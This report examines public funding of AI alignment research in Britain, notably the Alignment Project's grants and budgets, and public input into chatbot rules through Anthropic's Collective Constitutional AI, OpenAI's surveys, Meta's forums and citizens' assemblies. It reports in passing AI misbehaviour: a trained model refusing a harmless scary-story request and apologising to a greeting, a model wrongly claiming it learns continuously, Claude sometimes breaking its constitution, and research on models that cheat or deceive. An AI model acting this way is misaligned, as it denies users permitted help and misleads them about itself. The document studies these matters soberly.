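The institute started the project with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had announced grants for 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged about £450,000 if the institute gave out all £27 million. Teams could also get cloud computing credits and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

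Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams in any country could apply. Under the rules in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, staff first judged a short outline on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on the team's ability to deliver. They shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its plan and budget with a "research sponsor" chosen by the institute. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the final proposals, which is sensible because sponsors will want the proposals they worked on to succeed.

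In November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, appealed for more donors. He wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short (Irving, 2025). New backers had added £12 million by February, nearly enough to close the gap, but only 60 projects got grants. Reviewers presumably rejected some of the others on quality, and the money may also have run out, because 101 grants of average size would have cost about £45 million.

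### What the money buys

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone. The system also keeps track of where its training text came from and how far to trust it. If a forum user claims that the Moon landings were faked, the system should learn that somebody made the claim, without treating it as true.

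Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT received another grant. They work on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to behave well, such as auction rules that make honest bidding the best strategy. They want to design similar rules for AI systems. Developers can erase an AI system's memory, which gives the economists an option they never had with people. For example, a developer could offer a model the same chance to cheat a hundred times, erasing its memory after each one.

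Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many different settings of the parameters can do equally well in training, and developers can't predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training towards safer results.

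The Stanford team will also test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the result would be a spillover into capability research that every lab could use.

### The second round

In February DSIT announced a second round for summer 2026, and in March the institute still expected to reopen applications then. By August the institute was describing a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expected to run other grants for academics.

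The AI Security Institute's existing schemes are smaller. According to its *Grants*, the Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 a project for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse, and an earlier scheme funded 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI. A single large round can support a project for a year or two, but it gives a university little reason to create a permanent post in alignment, because nobody knows whether another will follow.

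### Who pays and who chooses

The British state contributes through the institute and two other research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Public bodies in Canada and Australia have also joined, along with foundations and investors including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The corporate backers are Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI.

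OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of what the institute raised after the launch. The gift would cover about 80 minutes of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. DSIT's announcement gives no figure for Microsoft or Anthropic, so the taxpayers' share is unclear.

Companies are helping to fund research on their own products and could tilt it in their favour. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed expert review. The dates support this, since Irving's team had picked its 100 or so promising applications by November and OpenAI's gift became public in February.

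But OpenAI was describing only its own grant. The fund's published rules let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start. At least one backer pays for particular projects. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reports that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a member of the coalition, funded two projects by Amii researchers. A company could in principle do the same and choose work that would help its products. The fund has no general rule against this, though there is no sign that any company has done it.

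The clearest conflict of interest involves the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the fund's advisory board and whose non-profit won a grant. The board guides the fund's research direction. According to the AI Security Institute, it also includes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Sydney Levine, who has a post at Google DeepMind. Separate reviewers assessed the proposals, so Bengio may have had no part in the decision. The field is so small that a board without such ties would exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

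Corporate money would be more worrying in a fund that investigated the donors' own models than in one that pays for theorems about incentives.

### The British budget for safety and for promotion

The Alignment Project is a small part of what Britain spends on AI safety. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, so the whole fund equals about five months of that budget. The British government had committed £360 million to the institute by May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million, without stating over what period.

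Spending to promote AI is much larger. The rows of this table overlap, so they can't be added up.

| British programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan in the 2025 Spending Review | £2 billion | Mostly growth and computing capacity, with £240 million for the institute |
| UK Research and Innovation, 2026 to 2030 | £1.6 billion | AI research and skills of all kinds |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Backing British AI companies |
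| Fundamental AI Research Lab, over six years | Up to £40 million | New AI methods |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | Alignment research, partly with money from outside government |

The institute's share of the 2025 plan was 12%, based on figures in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The share may have been lower, because the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes £2 billion as money for computing capacity alone. The £1.6 billion in DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* works out at £400 million a year, six times the institute's budget.

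The new research lab could cost more than the first round of the Alignment Project. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* reports that a vice-president of Google DeepMind chairs the panel that will choose who runs the lab. Industry therefore has a more direct role in deciding who gets this money than OpenAI claims to have in the alignment fund.

By contrast, *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £700 million for AI in the October 2026 Budget, of which at least £415 million, or 59%, is for security. The institute's £120 million is only 17% of the total. Most of the remaining security money pays for defences against disease and hacking, which Bengio and colleagues would count towards their one third but most donors to AI safety would not. A further £40 million will set up a unit to investigate AI agents that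 go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

In the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic are more generous to biosecurity, and will give a new British laboratory in that field up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits will cost the companies less than their list price and will introduce the laboratory's scientists to their products, but the offer is still more than seven times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

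### Other governments

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets about $10 million a year. The British institute's budget is nearly nine times that, though the UK economy is about an eighth the size of America's. This comparison covers only these two agencies and leaves out research grants from bodies such as the National Science Foundation. The gap is still striking because most frontier labs are American.

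Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes. In the European Union, the AI Office does this work. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that the AI Office and its British and American counterparts have to rely on outside expertise for their most basic duties. In early 2026 it made five grants to strengthen this kind of public testing and make it last. Founders Pledge raises money for such grants, so it has an interest in finding gaps. If it is right, private donors are supporting state oversight in some places. In Britain, the state is now paying for research that private donors used to fund almost alone.

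### The case for public money

Public money can pay for safety research that companies underfund, and the British fund was large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found that Open Philanthropy had put only about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The fund eventually grew to £27 million, or about $36 million, which is three times as much.

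Public money can also support ideas that labs would neglect. Few labs, for example, would have hired two economists to think about forgetting. Irving left Google DeepMind for the institute believing that most of the best safety research belonged inside companies, and now calls that "a bad take". *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) attributes the narrow range of labs' safety work to habit and groupthink as well as the labs' natural advantages. OpenAI agrees that labs have no special advantage in many kinds of research, particularly theory. They are probably right, though both have an interest in saying so, since Irving was about to start an independent non-profit and OpenAI would benefit from sharing responsibility for alignment.

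Applicants had to explain how they would share their findings, but the institute shows much of its own research only to certain companies and government agencies, which weakens the argument about free access to results. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since the institute's staff have got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax.

Supporters also point to accountability. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, says companies cannot be left to "mark their own homework". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of what it is now. Few of the private donors to AI safety have made a comparable sacrifice. However, DSIT is also responsible for getting Britain to adopt AI, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the alignment grants partly because distrust holds adoption back. The department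 may therefore be less keen on research that finds a popular product unsafe.

### The drawbacks

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute hoped to tell applicants the result in November. It announced the grants on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. Coefficient Giving took only six weeks over its larger grant to Resolution, which researchers from the institute helped to found, but it had one proposal to examine while the institute had over 800. The difference is therefore weaker evidence that civil servants are slow than it seems. The payment rules are harder to defend, because the institute normally pays monthly in arrears and a small non-profit has to find a researcher's salary before the grant covers it.

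Pay is another handicap. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000, and many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. It has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving left for family reasons and says friction with the rest of the government has eased.

Limited access to frontier models may do more damage. The institute has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models. It was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model before any public release, but only because Anthropic chose to give it access. Irving accepts that some research, such as work on full-scale reinforcement learning, is easiest inside a lab. The fund's compute credits can't make up for this. Its entire £27 million would have paid for less than three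 weeks of Anthropic's estimated safety compute in the first half of 2026.

A new government can also cut or redirect safety funding. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, in what DSIT (2025) called a "reset" towards security. But the institute's funding has so far survived a change of government. Sunak's Conservatives founded it in 2023, and the Labour government that replaced them gave it £240 million in 2025 and promised more in 2026. Grants for outside researchers have been less secure, since the institute shelved the second round within six months of DSIT announcing it.

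## Companies that asked the public how AI should behave

British taxpayers help pay for alignment research, but officials and expert reviewers decide what to fund. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all invited the public to help with a narrower decision, how a chatbot should behave. The best-documented attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology.

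The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A grading model reads two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses many such choices to train the chatbot. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's principles, drawing partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, argues that written principles allow the public to take part, because ordinary people can read them and propose others.

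### Collecting the rules

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 people to match American adults in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match them by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced a lot of nonsense. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people who were interested in AI. The researchers assumed this bias would be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but people can have heard of ChatGPT without having discussed AI in the past month.

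Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Each person had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They could agree, disagree or pass, but they could not reply to one another or give reasons, so the process was closer to a poll that lets people add questions than to a public dialogue.

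The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, and anything it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives the example of a rejected proposal to keep people with criminal records from using the AI, so participants could help decide how the chatbot talked but not who could use it. The paper accepts that reasonable people could disagree with these moderation decisions.

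### From votes to principles

Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then gave each statement a score for how well both groups liked it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Multiplying the shares means strong support in a large group cannot make up for strong opposition in a small one. In this invented example, group A has 700 members and group B has 300. The cut-off is 0.723, as in the experiment.

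| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give clear answers | 96% | 89% | 94% | 0.85 | Kept |
| Never flatter the user | 99% | 74% | 92% | 0.73 | Kept |
| Ask when a question is unclear | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | Dropped |
| Put the common good first | 90% | 36% | 74% | 0.32 | Dropped |
| Put individual liberty first | 30% | 90% | 48% | 0.27 | Dropped |

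A simple majority vote would have kept the first four statements. The method drops "Put the common good first" because most of group B does not support it. It also drops a statement that 80% of each group accepts, because when support is equal in the two groups, a statement needs about 85% in each to pass. With three groups, it would need about 90% in each.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so to keep the training comparable, the researchers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723, and more than half of the 275 statements fell below it. The length of a company's document, rather than a natural boundary between agreement and dispute, therefore determined how much agreement the public's ideas needed.

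The statements that failed in the real vote included two from the researchers' starting list, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting liberty above collective welfare. "AI should be an ordained minister" also failed, but simply because few people wanted it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would also bind those who disagreed. The scoring partly addresses this by protecting the smaller of the two groups, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group. A statement that offends 5% of the people in each group can still score 0.90.

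The researchers merged overlapping statements and rewrote them as instructions for the grading model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". After merging, an idea that many people had submitted counted no more than one from a single person. Anthropic was unsure whether this was the right choice.

The public's final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution, and about half of the concepts appeared in both. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Some of its principles were too vague to be useful, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Anthropic's list had about 15 principles on threats to humanity or an AI's own desires and power, while the public's had a handful. Participants may have cared less about these dangers or not thought of them while writing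 rules for a chatbot.

### How the public's model compared

Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The first versions were unusable because the training had rewarded harmlessness too heavily. One responded to "hey" by apologising for its harmful behaviour. Anthropic corrected the balance, but later said that using the same prompts to train both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

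| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, answers correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, answers correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The two models were about equally capable. Their ratings work like chess ratings and are based on people's comparisons of the models' answers. A lead of 22 points means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely significant, whereas Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. The paper also labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so the difference is weak evidence either way.

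The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether each model relied on stereotypes when a question didn't give enough information to answer it. A question might mention a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and ask which of them was bad with technology. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. Anthropic described the improvement as clear but small. The researchers report only one finished model for each constitution, so some of the gap could be due to chance in the training.

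On a test of political opinions, the public's model gave answers two to three percentage points less like those of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to behave quite differently from themselves.

Other results suggest that participants could not foresee what their rules would do. One principle told the model to choose the response that was "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story, the public's model refused, while the other model began to tell one. Another principle favoured answers that showed learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, whereas the other model correctly said that its training had fixed its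 knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour.

They had no direct test of whether the model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. Anthropic did add one idea from the public, a principle on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited this research.

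### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI funded similar experiments in 2023 through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that in these experiments public opinion shifted often, the selection of participants was biased, and views on polarising issues were hard to combine.

Later surveys were more directly linked to OpenAI's products because they were about the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the document.

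For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), another group of about 1,000 people, living in 19 countries, judged answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts, but the participants judged actual answers, so they had a better idea of the consequences than Anthropic's participants did.

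OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of answers, as seems likely, a random ranking would have scored 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

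The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, describes three of the outcomes:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns.
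- Many participants wanted the models to tailor political content more closely to its audience. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.
- A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed it, saying that it needed more research and safeguards.

Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Many participants had wanted this, but it was also likely to attract paying customers, and it's impossible to tell from the survey which mattered more to OpenAI.

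### Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums give participants more of a chance to change their minds. They use deliberative polling, in which people answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups and then answer it again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run the forums and publishes the results.

In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed which principles should guide how generative AI deals with its users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). A year later, 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents. One of their questions was how, not whether, agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis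 [April 2025]* (2025).

Broxmeyer (2024) writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta wants other companies, researchers and governments to benefit from the results as well. Meta is less specific about how it uses the results itself. It says its teams use the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", and that the forums often deal with long-term questions. It is hard to trace any particular change in Meta's AI products to a forum. Of the three companies, Meta has organised the most discussion, but OpenAI has given the clearest account of what it accepted and refused.

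### What guides the models of 2026

No current frontier model is known to use a constitution written by the public. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the main author, and four others contributed, according to VICE's *Claude’s Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). Anthropic treats this constitution as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave.

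Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders, including a California judge and a Vatican official, reviewed Anthropic's constitution. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic doesn't claim its constitution comes from the governed. Expert review can catch errors that a vote would miss, but Anthropic chose the experts.

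Microsoft published a code of conduct for its own AI that September. It rejects the idea of AI welfare or legal personhood, whereas Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. People are divided on this question, and Anthropic's scoring method would have dropped questions like it.

OpenAI's models have a somewhat stronger connection to public input. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that many changes to the Model Spec have come from public feedback, including feedback from deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. Other changes come from problems found in testing and the needs of new products. But dozens of employees have written the text, and a cross-company group approves the final version.

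Anthropic has also held two consultations far larger than the 2023 experiment, in which people described their hopes and fears about AI but did not draft rules for it. In late 2025 it surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, of whom 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes and 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI, according to Anthropic (2026). For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries.

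In 2026, Anthropic ran an advertising campaign inviting the public's hardest questions about AI, including who decides the rules. According to Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions*, the company promised to track and publicly report what it does in response. Those reports would make it easier to see whether Anthropic had ignored an answer, but they wouldn't prevent it from ignoring one.

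### Participation without power

Critics of such exercises argue that they let a company claim the public's approval without giving the public any power. The company chooses the question and the participants, and can disregard the result. For example, the instructions for Anthropic's experiment told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and that the company would use the rules to instruct its chatbot directly. But Anthropic used the rules in a research model, and Claude kept the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written, apart from the later addition on disability.

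Huang and colleagues saw some of this danger themselves. They write that they do not take lightly the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy, and they warn that their work could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run. They published their data and described their choices, so outsiders can at least check how they turned votes into principles.

Companies have good reasons not to treat the results as binding. OpenAI points out that its participants gave their preferences on particular prompts, without necessarily considering the effects on society. A person may reasonably like a political message tailored to their concerns, but millions of such messages could make it easy to manipulate an election. About 1,000 people recruited by a company also have no mandate to decide for everyone else who uses its models.

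That justifies refusing some requests, but it doesn't explain why the company alone should decide which ones. A company could promise in advance to adopt any proposal that passed a stated threshold unless an independent panel found it dangerous. It could also ask participants whether its final wording reflected what they meant, which OpenAI admits it did not do.

An official involved in Meta's forums told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to use democratic input but that "the commitment is very real". Rose (2026), who has worked on governance at several technology companies, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public would bring AI closer to what society expects, calm people's anxiety and boost adoption. The prospect of wider adoption is also a reason for suspicion, because a company that mainly wants more customers can get much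 of what it needs by merely appearing to listen.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions from those submitted by labs, researchers and the public. A lab could ignore all three, but it would then lose access to federal contracts. Frazier relies on government purchasing because a law dictating a constitution's contents would raise First Amendment problems, which *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) examines.

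Even a council with this power would control only the rules, and models do not always follow them. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, acknowledged at the Harvard event that Claude sometimes breaks its constitution. Safety researchers try to find out why this happens and prevent it, but no lab is known to have let the public decide how much to spend on that work or how fast to develop new models. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of the labs to consider how fast development should go.

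Anthropic's 2023 method would not work well for such decisions. Suppose 90% of each group agree that a lab should do more safety research, and 90% also agree that it should develop models that cure diseases sooner. Both statements score 0.81 and pass, although the two kinds of work compete for the same chips. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, but a lab's managers would still have to resolve conflicts over a compute budget.

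## Citizens' assemblies and the case for public dialogue

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Its members could be asked directly whether they would accept slower cures in return for more safety research. More than 1,000 assemblies and similar events have taken place worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* Belgium, Britain and Switzerland have each had one about AI.

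### The argument

The case for giving the public a say in AI development has four steps:

1. AI development puts risks on people who have not agreed to them.
2. How much risk to accept is a question of values, which expertise does not settle.
3. Ordinary people can judge that question well if they have time and evidence.
4. Their judgement should therefore affect the decision.

Someone who has never used a chatbot could still lose savings to an AI-assisted theft or, if the worst fears are right, die in a catastrophe caused by a system nobody controls. But lorries and power stations also endanger people who never agreed to them, and requiring everyone's consent to every risk would stop nearly all new technology. It would also ignore people who might die waiting for a drug that AI could have helped to find. Societies usually let a public authority set limits on such risks for everyone. No authority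 limits how a frontier lab divides its compute, so the lack of consent is a good argument for some public decision, though not necessarily one made by an assembly.

Experts cannot settle every question about AI with technical knowledge, even when they agree on the facts. Suppose they all thought that a faster programme of AI research would add a 1% risk of catastrophe and bring a cure for cancer five years sooner. Knowing about machine learning would not be enough to decide whether to accept that trade. A sceptic can reply that most real disputes are about the size of the risk, and that anyone who puts it at one in a million has no hard choice to make.

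Facts and values are hard to separate, however. Daniel Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency, where Fiorino worked, came to accept that scientists' assumptions can greatly change a risk estimate. When data are missing, someone must choose between a cautious assumption and an average one, and that choice depends partly on how much safety they want. Fiorino also recounts disputes over a nuclear plant in New York State and a runway at Boston's airport, in which people trusted whichever experts supported their side.

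The evidence on whether ordinary people can do better is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups tended to shift towards positions that members had supported in discussion. This link was stronger when members justified their positions well, but not when their arguments were novel. We would expect this pattern if members were weighing reasons, but a correlation can't prove that the reasons changed their minds.

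The European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds is a less flattering example. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, report that a member asked for a definition of the metaverse during the last working session. The organisers deserve much of the blame, because at the first weekend they left the experts' answers until the end and paired them with joke answers from an improvised comedy troupe. People need good information early, and a panel that doesn't provide it is a poor test of what they can understand. Laird (1993) notes that the public already takes part in decisions as technical as where to build nuclear power plants, how to dispose of hazardous waste and how much of a toxic chemical to allow in workplace air.

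### Speed, secrecy, rivals and parliaments

Even people who accept the first three steps may doubt that an assembly's judgement should affect what labs do, partly because assemblies are slow. The Belgian government's panel took more than three months to go from invitation letters to a final text, whereas OpenAI has had to halt training at short notice. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, answers that assemblies should not handle emergencies. They can set limits in advance, let officials act quickly within them, and later review whether the officials kept to them. Dividing a compute budget is closer to setting limits than to handling an emergency. OpenAI resets its budget every quarter, and a government could fix a safety floor for a year or more.

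Secrecy is also a smaller problem when the public discusses a budget than when it discusses an incident. Xiyue accepts that the details of a technical failure could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But people can discuss whether 6% of research compute is enough for safety without seeing a model's code. The lab would have to disclose its totals and give a fair account of what the alternatives would cost.

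Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer, because if Americans chose to slow down and China did not, they might lose their lead and get little safety in return. That is a reason to tell an assembly about China, and the assembly's members could make their advice conditional on what other countries do. The Belgian panel wanted global agreements on AI but warned that they could slow Europe down to the benefit of other powers. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* suggests a worldwide assembly instead, though members from countries that punish criticism of the government might not feel free to speak.

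Critics say citizens' assemblies take power away from elected representatives. Democracy Technologies reports that such arguments helped persuade Britain's Labour Party to drop a plan for assemblies. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, replied that their panel was never meant to replace legislators. That answers the objection only by limiting the panel's role, which makes the panel easier to ignore.

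The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, has a deeper objection: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Sixty people drawn by lot have not been elected and cannot be removed, so it would be hard to justify letting them overrule a parliament. The case for them is stronger where no parliament has acted, because the alternative is a decision by a few executives, whom the public did not elect either.

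### Three reasons to involve people

In a 1990 article, Fiorino compared five ways for the public to influence decisions about risk, including hearings, surveys and citizens' panels. Researchers still use Fiorino's three reasons for such participation. The normative reason is that people have a right to influence decisions that affect them. The instrumental reason is that taking part makes people more likely to trust and accept the decision. The substantive reason is that people know things experts don't, so the decision improves.

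A case from Denver in the 1960s illustrates the third. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) describes how planners in a federal anti-poverty programme saw local shops overcharging poor residents and concluded that the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else in the neighbourhood would do. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit services.

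The three reasons can conflict. If a lab runs a public dialogue to gain trust, it will be disappointed when people come away more worried, even if their worries are justified and would lead to a better decision. In interviews by Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues, environmental policy professionals mostly gave instrumental reasons for involving the public or said the law required it, which suggests that this conflict matters in practice.

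### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation and seen officials use the term for almost anything. Arnstein's ladder ranks types of participation by how much power they give citizens.

| Rung | What people can do |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats where decisions are made |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with those in power and share decisions |
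| 5. Placation | Advise, while those in power keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions in surveys and at meetings |
| 3. Informing | Learn what those in power have planned |
| 2. Therapy | Receive help to "adjust" their attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan on a committee with no power |

Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs non-participation and the next three tokenism. Anthropic's publication of its safety share would count as informing, and OpenAI's surveys about its Model Spec would count as consultation. The AI assemblies held so far belong on the fifth rung at best. No frontier lab is known to have offered the public a higher level of participation in decisions about its compute budget.

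Arnstein also explains why surveys are a weak guide to what people want. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted a playground for small children. Most didn't know what else was possible, so they asked for something small that they might get. If they had known free health insurance was an option, they might have put playgrounds much lower on the list.

Arnstein acknowledges some of the ladder's limits. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the powerful don't all want the same thing, nor do the powerless. A higher rung is also not always better. If a small group drawn by lot controlled a lab's budget, it would have power without answering to anyone, and most of the public would still have no say.

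### The Belgian panel

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel on AI during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. The Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes the process in detail.

The organisers posted 16,200 invitations to randomly chosen addresses and received 1,170 acceptances, or about 7%. From these they drew 60 people, balancing the group by region, language, age, sex, education and origin. They deliberately included more people aged 16 to 24 than their share of the population. Members received €320, and the organisers arranged childcare and hotel rooms for those who needed them. Only three dropped out. A draw like this can correct for age or region, but it can't fully correct for interest, since people who don't care about AI are less likely to give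 up three weekends for it.

At the first weekend, in February, members tried out 15 uses of AI and put questions to experts. In March they discussed themes they had chosen themselves, such as health, work and defence. In April they heard experts criticise their draft, revised it and voted on each part. Nearly everyone supported all nine of the resulting messages, which included these requests:

- AI should help workers without replacing them, and a tax on robots might pay for retraining.
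- The EU should treat deepfakes as a high risk, which its new AI Act did not do.
- People should be involved throughout important decisions that use AI, for example in medicine.
- Europe should invest much more in developing its own AI, through several companies instead of one giant.
- The EU should lead the way to global agreements on AI.

The members also asked decision-makers to follow up on their work. At a ceremony on 25 May, they received responses from the Belgian government, European institutions, companies and civil society. A vice-president of the European Commission congratulated them and hoped the panel had increased trust in politicians and institutions. The foreign ministry promised to pass their work on to politicians.

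It is hard to find any decision that the panel changed. Its work was supposed to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which European leaders adopted a month after the ceremony. But the organisers expected details about AI to go out of date quickly, so they had asked for a broad vision and discouraged specific recommendations. That makes it hard to check whether the leaders followed the panel's advice.

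### Citizenwashing

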